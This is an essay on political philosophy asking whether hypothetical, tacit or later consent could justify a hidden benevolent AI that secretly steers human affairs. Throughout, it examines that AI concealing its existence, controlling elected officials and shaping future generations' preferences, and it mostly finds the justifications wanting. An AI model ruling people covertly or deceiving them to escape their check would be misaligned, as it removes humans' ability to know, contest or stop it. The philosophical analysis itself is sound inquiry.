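# Hypothetical consent as a justification for rule the governed do not know about

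## The hidden guardian and the kinds of consent it might claim

Hypothetical consent is consent that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions, such as being fully informed. Doctors rely on it when they treat unconscious patients, and philosophers since Kant have used it to explain how a state may rule people who never agreed to its rule. A *hidden guardian*, meaning a powerful and benevolent AI that steers human affairs while concealing that it exists or that it rules, could use the same defence. No such AI exists yet, but one could argue that people would agree to its rule if they knew everything, even though it never asked them.

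The physicist Max Tegmark describes such a case, the "protector god", in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. According to the summary in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), this is an AI with almost unlimited knowledge and power that makes people as happy as it can. It intervenes only in ways that leave them feeling in control of their own destiny, and it hides well enough that many of them doubt it exists. Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" runs society by strict rules that everybody knows come from an AI, and most people think this is a good thing. A pollster could ask the dictator's subjects whether they approve of their ruler, but asking the protector god's subjects would mean asking many of them about something they doubt exists.

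Most of the thinking relevant to the guardian concerns human rulers, and some of it may not apply. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of governance have always presumed that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds, and proposes conditions, including legitimacy, that rule by a far more capable system would have to meet. Still, the guardian's defence borrows its central idea from the older theories, so it is fair to judge that defence by what those theories can support.

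### The claim, step by step

Spelled out, the guardian's argument runs as follows.

1. Ruling people without their consent wrongs them, unless something else does the work that consent would have done.
2. Nobody has consented to the guardian's rule, and the guardian cannot ask without ending the concealment on which its good works depend.
3. If people knew all the relevant facts, they would agree to the guardian's rule, concealment included.
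4. Where a ruler cannot ask people, the fact that they would agree does the work of consent.
5. Hidden rule wrongs people in no other way.
6. So the guardian may rule in secret.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but they need quite different kinds of support. Premise 3, that informed people would agree, is a prediction. Evidence about human preferences is relevant to it once someone has specified what those people know and what they are agreeing to. Premise 4 is a moral principle, so no survey could establish it, and its defenders must answer Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Republican political theorists would reject premise 5, which is easy to accept without noticing, because they object to domination, meaning exposure to a power one does not control, however kindly its holder behaves.

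The "cannot" in premise 2 is also somewhat doubtful. A doctor cannot question an unconscious patient, but the guardian could announce itself tomorrow. It stays silent because it expects the announcement to spoil what it is trying to do. That may be a good reason, but the silence is still a choice, unlike the patient's coma.

### What consent does

The main effect of consent is to make permissible what would otherwise be wrong. In *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, the philosopher Angela Sun (2025) gives the example of a haircut, which wrongs the person if done without their permission. Consent and its close relatives can also create duties, such as the duty to pay rent after signing a lease. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, calls these powers magical because people change one another's rights and obligations simply by deciding to. Sun lists two conditions for valid consent that almost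 everyone accepts, that the person be informed and that nobody coerce them, and adds that they need to know more when more is at stake (more for surgery than for a haircut).

*Express consent* is consent in words, as when a customer tells the hairdresser to start cutting. *Tacit consent* is consent by conduct or silence in a setting where these count as agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* gives the example of a board meeting at which the chair proposes a date and asks for objections. A member who stays silent has agreed to the date if the silence is voluntary and people understand it as agreement. Express and tacit consent are both *actual consent* because the person was presented with the matter on a particular occasion and responded to it.

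With *hypothetical consent* there was no such occasion. The philosopher David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) begins with a patient who arrives at an emergency room unconscious and needs a blood transfusion to live. She cannot agree to it, but surely she would, and perhaps that is enough to permit the transfusion. In a harder case, a traveller is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. A bystander who shares no language with the traveller, and has no time to wait for an interpreter, holds the traveller back by force. The traveller is awake and resisting, and the bystander appeals to what the traveller would say if properly informed. The guardian's subjects also lack a crucial fact, but the guardian speaks their language and has ample time to tell them.

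"People would agree" can also mean two things, which David Estlund separates in *Normative Consent and Authority*. The claim can be about particular people, given the attitudes they actually have. Estlund imagines a patient who plays the saxophone and sings. He would lose the fingers of his left hand in an operation, but without it a disease will spread until he can no longer sing. His choice would depend on what he cares about, and someone who cares about other things might choose differently. The claim can instead be about what anyone who met some standard of rationality or morality would accept, which is how social contract theorists usually mean it. Estlund finds it easier to see a connection to the person's own will in the saxophonist's case, where the answer at least comes from his own beliefs and desires. A guardian speaking for billions of people with different attitudes will be tempted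 by the second reading, because it gives one answer for everybody.

*Normative consent*, Estlund's own proposal, is consent that a person would be wrong to refuse, so that a refusal has no effect. Nearly everyone agrees that consent can be void, for instance when someone extracts it by threats, and Estlund asks why a refusal should always count, whatever the reasons behind it. In his example, an airliner has crashed and a flight attendant starts directing a rescue that will save many passengers if nearly everyone helps. A passenger who could help refuses to take orders. Estlund suggests that because refusing is plainly wrong, it doesn't release the passenger, who comes under the attendant's authority just as if he had agreed.

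This looks promising for the guardian, especially since Estlund does not require that anyone be asked for consent. If a refusal would have had no effect, a person loses nothing that matters by never getting the chance to refuse. But the example depends on facts that everyone in the wreck can see, and on an attendant who stands up and gives orders. To use the idea, the guardian would have to show that refusing a *secret* ruler would be wrong, which is much harder than showing that one should help at a crash. The idea itself is also open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority raises another reading, on which a void refusal leaves everyone's duties unchanged. The passenger already had a duty to help, and the most that follows from the void refusal is that the attendant may ask again.

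*Later endorsement* is approval given after the fact by someone who wasn't asked beforehand. Parents often count on it. Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will one day see their wisdom. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) argues that later approval can justify an act just as prior consent can, if it is the right kind of approval. For Chwang, the person must not mind the act, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and they can come to not mind it afterward as well as before. Being glad about the outcome is not enough. If a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and a poisonous scorpion turns out to have just crawled inside, the owner can be delighted at how things went and still demand payment for the bag.

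Sun replies with the case of a surgeon repairing a broken nose. The patient has clearly refused cosmetic work, but the surgeon, a very good judge of what patients will like, does some anyway, and the patient wakes up and loves the result. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him. This seems right, although the patient's refusal strengthens the example, and the guardian's subjects have said nothing. The guardian also has a more basic difficulty in appealing to later endorsement, because Chwang's defence covers someone who acts because they reasonably expect later approval, and a guardian that means to stay hidden for good cannot expect any.

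### Permission to rule and the duty to obey

A ruler might want both legitimacy and political obligation from consent, and the two are easy to confuse. *Legitimacy* is moral permission to rule, including permission to use force or influence over others. *Political obligation* is a moral duty of the governed to obey. Locke thought that consent to government brought both, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the dominant view has long been that legitimate authority comes with a duty of obedience.

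They can come apart, though. An army that occupies territory in a just war may have good moral grounds for controlling the inhabitants, who may nonetheless owe it no obedience and may be justified in trying to escape. The distinction matters here because hypothetical consent might support one and not the other. Cynthia Stark, in *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy*, argues for just this split: the fact that people would have agreed to an arrangement may not bind them to obey, but it can show that the arrangement is legitimate. (Usage varies. Stark means by legitimacy the justice of political arrangements, while A. John Simmons, a leading defender of actual consent, builds the power to impose a duty to obey into the word.)

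The conclusion of the guardian's argument is only that the guardian may rule, which is probably all it needs. Estlund defines authority as the power to require actions by commanding them, and a ruler nobody knows about issues no commands that anyone could recognize as its own. A duty owed to the guardian would start to matter only once people discovered it. Nothing in the six steps implies that they would then have to leave it in place, because the guardian could be permitted to rule even if everyone else were free to switch it off.

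Permission alone is also a rather thin relation between a ruler and the ruled. The encyclopedia's entry on authority describes a society held together only by justified coercion as administering its members' activities without engaging them as moral persons. People in an occupied town at least know who they are dealing with and can decide whether to cooperate.

### Why a ruler would need consent at all

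The guardian might reject premise 1 and point to its results instead. Locke gave the classic reason for thinking that results are not enough. Adults have an equal natural right to freedom, so none is by nature under another's command, and nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent". Critics answer that people without a government are not very free either, because they disagree about their rights and trespass on one another. A reasonably just state protects each person's freedom better than having no state would, so these critics question why that protection should require everyone's consent.

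Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of authority along these lines. On his view, one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the first's directives as binding than by deciding alone. For example, a citizen who already has reason to pay a fair share toward common needs does better by letting the state fix the amount. The test concerns people who accept directives and try to follow them, which nobody can do with directives they cannot recognize. Even a hidden AI guardian that reasons better than any human may therefore do people a great deal of good without having authority over them in Raz's sense.

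A second reason for requiring consent is respect for the governed. Governments exist partly because people disagree about what to do, and a ruler that ignores its subjects' opinions shows them too little respect, even if it is wise and decides correctly. Those opinions must also be informed. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes this point against replacing votes with an AI system that infers what the public wants, because people cannot commit themselves to something they do not understand. People under such a system would at least know it existed, whereas the subjects of a hidden guardian would not.

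By claiming that people would agree to its rule, the guardian of premises 3 and 4 concedes the main point, that their say counts for something. If good results were sufficient, it would not need that claim.

### Which test comes first

Human governments have been in a similar position for centuries. Hume objected to Locke that nearly all states arose from violence and that hardly anyone has expressly agreed to the state they live under. Edmundson (2011) calls this the "problem of massive nonconsent" and notes that theorists have responded by stretching consent to cover tacit or hypothetical agreement, which has seemed untrue to the original idea of willingly agreeing.

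That is a reason to look for actual consent first, since it would be the guardian's strongest ground. As Enoch observes, when someone complains that another person is using their property, showing that they agreed to it settles the complaint. If people had consented to the guardian even tacitly, premises 3 and 4 would be unnecessary. We need to specify exactly what people are supposed to agree to, and then ask what their agreement would justify, only if they have not actually consented. These steps come before any evidence about how people would answer, because there is no point in predicting agreement that would justify nothing. Consent in advance comes after that, as a possible repair if hypothetical consent falls short. Premise 5 is the last test, because a guardian could pass all the others and still wrong people by holding a power over them that they cannot check.

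## Can people tacitly consent to a ruler they do not know exists?

Nobody has agreed in words to a hidden guardian's rule, so any actual consent to it would have to be tacit. Locke gave perhaps the most generous account of tacit consent in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). If people have not consented to the guardian by his standard, they probably have not by a stricter one.

### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

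Locke held that only a person's own consent can subject them to a government, but that this consent need not be declared. He argued that anyone who has "any possessions, or enjoyment" of any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws. Owning land, lodging for a week, or "barely travelling freely on the highway" is enough, so in effect anyone present in the territory consents.

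Locke argued that people who join a commonwealth put their property under its jurisdiction along with themselves, since it would make no sense to join a society that regulates property and then exempt one's own. Anyone who later inherits, buys or rents the land takes it on the same terms. The duty this creates "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so an owner who has given only tacit consent may sell the land and join another commonwealth, or start a new one on unclaimed land. Locke required an express promise for membership. Living quietly under a country's laws does not make someone a member, just as a long stay in another family's house does not make a guest the host's subject for life.

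On this account, the guardian's subjects seem to consent tacitly, since they travel on roads that it helps to keep safe and it does not matter what they have in mind. But a traveller on an English highway could find out whose highway it was, and could leave. A guardian that steers human affairs everywhere leaves no other commonwealth to join and no empty land beyond its reach, so a duty that ends when the enjoyment ends would in practice last for life.

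Scholars also disagree about whether Locke was describing consent. Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, quotes the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who asked why Locke bothered with a social contract "if it turns out in the end that everyone is automatically obligated". Pitkin concluded that Locke bases the duty to obey on the quality of the government, which brings him close to a theory of hypothetical contract. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, thinks this is a mistake, because consent can be necessary without being sufficient. A promise to help a friend commit murder does not bind, but a promise to give the friend half of one's income does, and that duty still comes from the promise. If Pitkin is right, a guardian that appeals to Locke must still defend hypothetical consent. If Simmons is right, the guardian needs to point to something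 its subjects did that was an act of consent.

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, denied that staying in a country amounts to tacit consent. He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. Such a peasant no more consents by staying than a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, if he was carried aboard asleep and would have to jump into the ocean to get off.

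Once Hume's passenger wakes, he can see that he is at sea and knows that somebody is in command, whereas the guardian's subjects do not know that it rules them. Another remark in Hume's essay fits them better, that we can infer consent from residence only "where a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". People born under a monarchy generally think they owe the king allegiance by birth, so it would be absurd to treat their staying as a decision in his favour. The guardian's subjects do not think that its rule depends on their choice either, since they have never thought about its rule. For Hume, the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its prince, government and laws.

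### What silence needs in order to count

Simmons agrees with Hume that hardly anyone has consented to the state they live under, but thinks that tacit consent is fairly common outside politics. In his example of the silent board members, their silence gives the chairman, Jones, a right he does not normally have to move the meeting. The consent is tacit because the members express it by staying silent. A member who has fallen asleep is not expressing anything, and so has not consented.

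Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count as consent:

1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person who objects.

The last two exclude a chairman who accepts objections only from members who can do a perfect back handspring, and one who is also the local magistrate and jails dissenters.

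A hidden guardian fails the awareness condition however careful or kind it is, because people who do not know it exists cannot know there is anything to consent to. For the same reason, it fails the conditions that people know how to object and by when. People often complain about how the world is going, but they do not know that complaining might count as refusing a ruler, or that not complaining might count as accepting one.

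It is less clear whether a hidden guardian meets Simmons's conditions on the ease and consequences of objecting. A benevolent guardian presumably would not punish anyone for objecting, so perhaps it meets the condition about consequences. But nobody can easily object to something they have never conceived of. Even if someone did object and the guardian heard, it probably could not leave that person alone while steering everything around them, so the objection would change nothing. Simmons does not list a requirement that objections make a difference, but he seems to assume one in his example. If Jones meant to move the meeting whatever anyone said, his call for objections would be a sham.

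Ordinary states also do badly on this test, and the guardian might complain that the standard is too high for any ruler. But states fail for different reasons, since a state could ask its citizens whether they consent. In Plato's *Crito*, the laws of Athens tell Socrates that any Athenian who reaches adulthood and dislikes them may take his property and go, and that whoever stays has agreed to obey. Simmons thinks a formal procedure of this kind could easily satisfy the first three conditions. His doubts concern what people would lose by leaving, because home, family and friends cannot be "packed on the boat with one's books and television set".

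Klosko objects that a state which tells its eighteen-year-olds to consent or leave is coercing them. A sick man who promises to obey a hospital's rules is bound by the promise, even though he would die without treatment. But the promise is void if the hospital's agent infected him to extract it. The state resembles the hospital that infected its patient, because it creates the predicament and then offers agreement as the way out.

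The main obstacle to tacit consent under a visible state is the burden of refusing, which reformers have proposed ways to reduce. Under the guardian, the obstacle is that people don't know it exists, and the only reform that would help is to tell them. Klosko's point about who caused the predicament seems to apply to ignorance as well as coercion, because the guardian has deliberately kept its subjects from knowing about it. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, a paper on how software agents should obtain consent, includes among the criteria for valid consent that the party receiving it has not misled the party giving it.

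### Agreeing to whoever keeps the peace

The guardian could reply that people often consent to someone whose name they do not know. Hobbes argues in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, that anyone who voluntarily joins an assembly has tacitly covenanted to accept whatever the majority decides. If the assembly is choosing a sovereign, its members can be committed to the winner before they know who it will be. Perhaps everyone who wants peace has likewise consented to whoever keeps it, which in this case is the guardian.

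A person can consent to a ruler without knowing who it will be. But someone who enters Hobbes's assembly knows that it is about to make a decision and that they will have to live with the result. Someone who merely wants peace has not joined any such assembly. Simmons distinguishes consent as an attitude of approval from consent as an act, and holds that only the act changes anyone's rights. I may admire the way my neighbour manages money without having authorised her to manage mine. It is also misleading to count people as supporters of a hidden AI because they say they support whoever keeps the peace. They are thinking of police and courts, and their words fit the AI only by accident.

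Even a deliberate collective decision can fail to give anyone authority if its result stays secret. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders a resident to pick up some rubbish and cannot show any right to give the order. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give its constables authority and failed. The guardian might object that it gives no orders and seeks only permission. But Lazar's further reason for publicity applies to permission too. People can withdraw consent, and to do so they need to know what they have authorised. Whether people could knowingly agree in advance to a protector they will never identify is a separate question, because they would at least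 have made a decision.

### Agreeing to institutions that the guardian steers

Most adults in democracies have taken part in visible institutions, for instance by voting. The political theorist J. P. Plamenatz thought that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins it. Simmons replies that the average voter may have little awareness of taking part in anything and no intention of consenting to anything. Even if Plamenatz is right, the voter has consented only to the winner holding the office. If the guardian decides what the winner does, the voter's consent does not cover that arrangement.

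Locke's remarks on usurpation support this. The *Second Treatise of Government* describes usurpation as a change in the persons who rule that need not change the forms of government, and treats the choice of those persons as no less necessary a part of lawful government than its form. Later, Locke, in *Of the Dissolution of Government*, says that people are at liberty to resist when others, without any delegation from society, take the place of those it appointed to declare the public will. Locke was thinking of usurpers whom everyone could see. The guardian leaves the officials in their seats, and they may sincerely believe that they are deciding things. It is hard to see why that should help, if the decisions are no longer theirs. (A guardian that did no more than send an official an anonymous warning now and then would be a much milder case, and I doubt that there is a sharp line between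 the two.)

Jeremy Bentham mocked the idea that people can consent through someone else. In a passage that Simmons quotes, a judge assures the English that all their laws have the "virtual consent of the whole kingdom". Bentham answers with a ruler of Morocco who congratulates his people on the same good fortune, telling them that their virtual representative makes all their laws, "and I am he".

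A guardian that the institutions knew about would have a better case than one that conceals itself from everyone who could refuse it. Lazar accepts that some uses of power need secrecy. An army cannot explain its AI-assisted decisions to the enemy, but it can explain them in a secure setting to the elected representatives of the people it defends. A parliament might employ a guardian that the public had never heard of, under rules for secret programmes that the public had approved. The public might then authorise the guardian through its representatives, who would know what they were authorising and could stop it.

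### Accepting what it provides

Simmons thinks that Locke's travellers and landowners have not consented to anything, but that Locke may still have noticed a real source of obligation and wrongly called it consent. Someone who joins a game of baseball may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having agreed to, because it would be unfair to play and then ignore them. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed this idea into the *principle of fair play*, according to which people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe it to the other participants to do their part.

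In Simmons's example, a neighbourhood with polluted water votes to dig a well. Jones votes against it and refuses to pay, but then takes water from the well every night. He owes his share, even if he shouts while filling his bucket that he will never consent. The principle appeals to the guardian because people can incur such a duty without realising that their actions create one.

They do have to accept the benefit, not merely receive it. Robert Nozick attacked the principle by describing people who throw books into strangers' houses and then demand payment. Simmons answers that the strangers have accepted nothing. Benefits such as public order reach everyone, whether they want them or not. He counts a person as accepting such a benefit only if they take it willingly and knowingly, which includes understanding that it comes from the scheme. Jones knows whose well it is. If he had thought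 it was a natural spring, he would not have been cheating anyone. The guardian's subjects are in a similar position, because they do not know that the guardian brings them peace and prosperity.

Receiving a benefit does not seem to be enough to oblige someone to contribute to it, though some people feel that it is. Simmons considers Willie, a tenant who enjoys his neighbours' tidy gardens but thinks they are not worth the weekend work the neighbours ask of him. Many would call Willie a freeloader. But a salesman who works in the same streets all week enjoys the gardens just as much, and it would be absurd to demand that he come back on Saturday to weed.

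Even if receiving benefits were enough to create a duty of fair play, that duty would not justify the guardian's rule. Fair play creates duties among people who share the burdens of a common effort, and the guardian's subjects are not knowingly engaged in one. A duty to contribute would also not amount to permission to rule, just as Jones's debt to his neighbours for the water does not entitle them to run his household.

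### The agreement nobody reads

A hidden guardian might be a well-known AI whose rule is secret. Suppose it works as a popular assistant, and a sentence somewhere in its terms of service gives it general authority to direct human affairs. Hundreds of millions of people click "I agree". In form this is express consent, and anyone could have read the sentence.

According to Singh, click-through agreements like these follow a doctrine called *notice and choice*, which goes back to Alan Westin's 1967 work on privacy. On this view, an organisation respects people's privacy if it discloses what it will do with their information and asks them to agree. The doctrine spread because it is easy to implement. In practice, users cannot work out how others will combine and share their information, and they accept whatever the terms are because the terms are complicated and non-negotiable.

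Lazar dismisses both this sort of agreement and hypothetical consent as "not worth the paper it isn't written on". Better information might help, but he doubts it would be enough, for two reasons. First, when people share data about themselves, companies can infer things about others who agreed to nothing, and nobody has the authority to accept such burdens on other people's behalf. Second, consent has moral effect only if the person had a reasonable alternative, and giving up the digital world altogether is too great a sacrifice to be one.

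Both problems are worse for the guardian. Its rule affects everyone, including people who have never used the assistant, and deleting the assistant would not free anyone from it. Wording the sentence is also a problem, because if it is clear, someone will eventually read it and tell the press, and if it is vague enough to prevent that, even a careful reader will not have understood what they were agreeing to.

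### People who suspect

Many people in Tegmark's protector-god scenario doubt that their ruler exists, so presumably others believe that it does. A woman who has worked out that something is steering events might like the results and keep quiet. She then approves of how she is ruled, but her silence is not consent, because nobody has asked her anything and she has no reason to think that anyone is waiting for her answer.

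Suppose she goes further and says to an empty room that whoever is doing this may carry on. Simmons allows that his conditions no longer have to hold once a person confirms that their silence was meant as consent. She seems to have consented, at least to as much of the arrangement as she has guessed, and a guardian with almost unlimited knowledge may even have heard her. But she speaks only for herself. Locke held that a father cannot bind his children "by any compact whatsoever", and neither she nor the engineers who built the guardian have a better claim to bind her neighbours. If the man next door says to an empty room that he wants whoever is doing this to stop, his refusal should count as much as her agreement, but the guardian will still rule him.

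Tacit consent is therefore impossible for anyone who has no idea that the guardian exists. Consent is deliberate, and nobody can deliberately permit something they have never thought of by staying silent about a question they have not heard. People who suspect the guardian exists can consent, but they are very unlikely to do so tacitly, because they live in no setting where silence means consent. The guardian could drop hints so that more people suspect, at some risk to its secrecy. Until it does, it can claim actual consent from the few people who have voiced it aloud while alone, and for everyone else it has to rely on what they would have said if asked.

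## Stating exactly what people are supposed to agree to

The guardian's subjects have done nothing that counts as consent, so the guardian has to argue that they would agree if they knew about its rule. Two people could accept the same facts about human psychology and still disagree about whether this is true, because the claim doesn't specify whom to ask, what to tell them, how far to idealize them, or which alternatives to offer them. The claim is neither true nor false until someone settles these questions, and a different answer to any one of them can change whether the subjects would agree.

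### Whom to ask

A doctor with an unconscious patient only has to consider what that patient would agree to. The guardian rules everyone, so "people" might mean every living adult, everyone alive including infants, or everyone who will ever live under its rule. If it intends to rule indefinitely, most of its subjects have not been born yet.

Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that hypothetical consent does not work for future people who would inherit genetic changes. Doctors may know a formerly competent patient's values well enough to predict her choice, but nobody can consult the values of someone who will live two centuries from now, or foresee how culture, technology and political argument will have shaped them. Gunderson also rejects presuming consent to goods that are useful whatever else a person wants, such as intelligence or a good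 memory, because for any such good we can imagine someone whose values would lead them to reject it. He borrows an example from Jürgen Habermas of people for whom memory is a curse because they have things they need to forget.

Peace and health are perhaps harder to refuse, but the guardian needs people to agree to the secret rule that comes with them. Gunderson would rather set consent aside here and weigh the reasons for and against the act directly. The guardian would then again have to justify its rule over future subjects by its results.

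The guardian could wait and consider what later generations think once they exist, but by then it will have influenced how they grew up. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems change their users' preferences, points out that defining a good system as one that satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets their compliance by shaping what they want. Agreement from people raised under the guardian is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from people who were not, and after a few generations everyone alive will have grown up under it.

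### What to tell them

The traveller at the unstable bridge lacked a single fact. People would have far more to learn about the guardian, and their answer probably depends on how much of it they hear. A woman who learns only that a hidden AI has prevented three wars may well be grateful. Suppose she then learns that it also kept her from getting a job abroad, because her staying at home would have some good effect twenty years later. She might still approve, but it would not be surprising if she changed her mind.

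Asking what fully informed people would say does not remove the problem. Nobody could take in everything that such an AI has done to billions of lives, so someone has to choose what to tell them, and that choice can mislead them even if every statement is true. In *Position*, a paper arguing against training AI on aggregated human preferences, Kazeev and Phan (2026) count strategically incomplete statements as dishonest, along with false ones.

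Concealment creates a problem that better information cannot solve, because the guardian's arrangement requires people not to know about it. Once someone tells the woman, even in imagination, she no longer meets that condition. If she says "carry on", she is agreeing to rule by a guardian she knows about, but the hidden guardian needs permission to rule her while she does not know.

Someone who would consent if asked may still object to not being asked. Enoch discusses an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which you want to borrow a book from a colleague who is away. He would gladly lend it to you if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without his actual consent. It would be a mistake to conclude that you need not ask him because he would say yes. The guardian makes the same mistake if it reasons that it need not tell people because they would agree if told.

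In such cases, Enoch suggests asking what the colleague's *ideal adviser* would recommend, rather than what the colleague would do if you asked him. The ideal adviser is an improved version of the colleague who advises on how others should treat him as he actually is. This adviser knows how the colleague feels about his books and presumably recommends leaving this one on the shelf. Likewise, the right question about the guardian is whether the woman's ideal adviser would recommend that a guardian rule her without her knowledge or agreement. Her willingness to live under a guardian who ruled openly does not answer that question. The adviser might still say yes, for instance because she thinks the woman would be happier not knowing. Whether the adviser's opinion should count as the woman's own depends on how the two differ.

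### How far to improve them

Enoch compares two unconscious patients who need blood transfusions. One is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. Both would refuse if they woke up with their current beliefs and fears. Enoch stipulates that neither the faith nor the fear would survive if the patients became rational, so their rational versions would presumably both accept. A doctor who wants to give the transfusion can therefore claim hypothetical consent by choosing which version of the patient to consider. People's objections to a hidden AI might also rest on religion, or on a fear of machines that they cannot defend, and a guardian could discount either kind of objection by considering sufficiently idealized versions of those people.

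Philosophers have examined this sort of improvement most closely in *full-information accounts* of what is good for a person. These accounts are motivated by the fact that people often want things because they are mistaken. A hiker may want to drink from a stream because he doesn't know it is polluted, but drinking from it would not be good for him. Peter Railton's version starts with an actual person, A. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's essays, quotes the central thought experiment, in which A gains "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full factual information, and so becomes A+. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, which can differ from what A+ wants for himself because their needs differ. A+ already knows the way home and doesn't need a map, but he would want A to carry one.

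A full-information account is a theory of what is good for people, and something can be good for a person who has never permitted it. If the guardian could show that everyone's fully informed self (A+) recommends its rule, it would have shown that its rule benefits them. To show that they consent, it would also need a reason to treat the advice of A+ as the actual person's (A's) own decision.

Connie Rosati doubts that the advice has this kind of authority even about what is good for A. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* under the same title, says her first objection starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, explains that Rosati also objects that a full-information account identifies a person with her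 current motivations, while she may have conflicting ideals about what kind of person to be. Someone might mostly want comfort, for example, but also want to become a person who cares less about comfort and runs her own life. Her A+ may welcome the guardian if it starts from the desire for comfort, but may not if it starts from the ideal. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are among her motivations, so A+ will take them into account. That seems a fair answer to the charge that A+ ignores her ideals, but it leaves open how much weight they get against her liking for comfort.

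Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. To compare the lives A might lead, A+ has to know what each is like. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's paper by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives A+ three options. If he does not live the lives, he may miss things that only experience can teach. If he lives them in turn and remembers them all, he brings to each life memories that A would not have had, so it is no longer quite the life A would lead. If he forgets each life before starting the next, he may judge them differently at different times, and we then need a way to decide which judgement is correct.

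Life under a hidden guardian is especially hard for A+ to assess, because living that life includes believing that nobody is in charge. A+ cannot have that experience while he remembers the guardian, and if he forgets the guardian, he cannot compare the experience with the alternative while he is having it.

Gwern thinks Sobel asks too much, because agents following any moral theory will sometimes make mistakes, and an adviser who may make them can also work with incomplete information. He also reports replies from Stephen Campbell, who argues that a rough ranking of lives is enough, as when people compare flavours of ice cream, and Anton Tupa, who argues that an adviser can assess a life without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. These replies probably save full-information accounts for many ordinary choices, although philosophers still dispute Railton's version. Zhuang (2025)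 argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that it can hardly achieve all its goals at once. But an adviser who makes rough comparisons will sometimes be unable to say which of two lives is better, and the guardian needs a definite yes.

There is also the question of why A should defer to A+ at all. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on theories that define value by idealized attitudes, concludes that a person's hypothetical selves cannot tell her what to value unless she chooses to let them. If that is right, a guardian cannot appoint an idealized version of someone to speak for her, because the appointment is hers to make. (Enoch has a more general test for when idealizing is legitimate, which turns on why actual consent matters in the first place.)

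### Which alternatives to offer

Even with the first three choices settled, the answer can depend on what people are comparing. In the following invented example, 100 informed people rank three possibilities.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Open guardian | Hidden guardian | No guardian |
| 25 | Hidden guardian | Open guardian | No guardian |
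| 35 | No guardian | Open guardian | Hidden guardian |

If people choose between a hidden guardian and none, the first two groups choose the hidden one, which wins 65 to 35. The guardian could then truthfully report that nearly two thirds of informed people prefer its rule to having no guardian. But if they choose between an open guardian and a hidden one, the groups of 40 and 35 both choose the open one, which wins 75 to 25. The open guardian also beats having none, 65 to 35. If everyone names a favourite, the hidden guardian comes last.

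The guardian may object that an open guardian isn't a real option, because disclosure would ruin its work. People should then compare the hidden guardian with an open one as it would actually turn out, including whatever goes wrong after the announcement. Suppose the 100 had not considered this and some now change their minds. The hidden guardian needs 26 more supporters for a majority over the open one. It might get them if disclosure would be disastrous, but the only estimate of the damage comes from the guardian. "No guardian" is also vague. It could mean the world as it was before the guardian arrived, or a world in which human institutions had learned to manage without one. The list leaves out compromises, such as a guardian that hides for ten years and then reveals itself.

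### What the guardian owes the 35

Even if the choice between a hidden guardian and none were the right one to ask about, 65 people cannot consent on behalf of the other 35. A doctor may not give the Christian Scientist a transfusion just because most patients would accept one. Likewise, a majority's answer in a survey about emergency research does not show what the patient on the stretcher would say. Elections bind people who voted for the losing side, but those people know they lost and can complain and try again. The 35 would not know that a decision had been made, so they could not contest it.

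Since the guardian probably cannot steer the world while leaving the 35 alone, it might restrict itself to actions that they would accept too. Perhaps they would let it stop a nuclear war but not choose their governments. This would respect them, but the guardian would have to give up most of its programme.

The guardian could also disclose itself. Disclosure would move the 35 from their last choice to their second and the 40 from their second to their first, while the 25 would drop from their first to their second. Rankings don't measure how strongly people feel, and perhaps the 25 would be miserable if they knew. But unless they would lose much more than the others would gain, it is hard to see how the guardian could justify its secrecy to the 35.

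### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to make all of these choices for all of humanity. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The AI should then act where those wishes agree.

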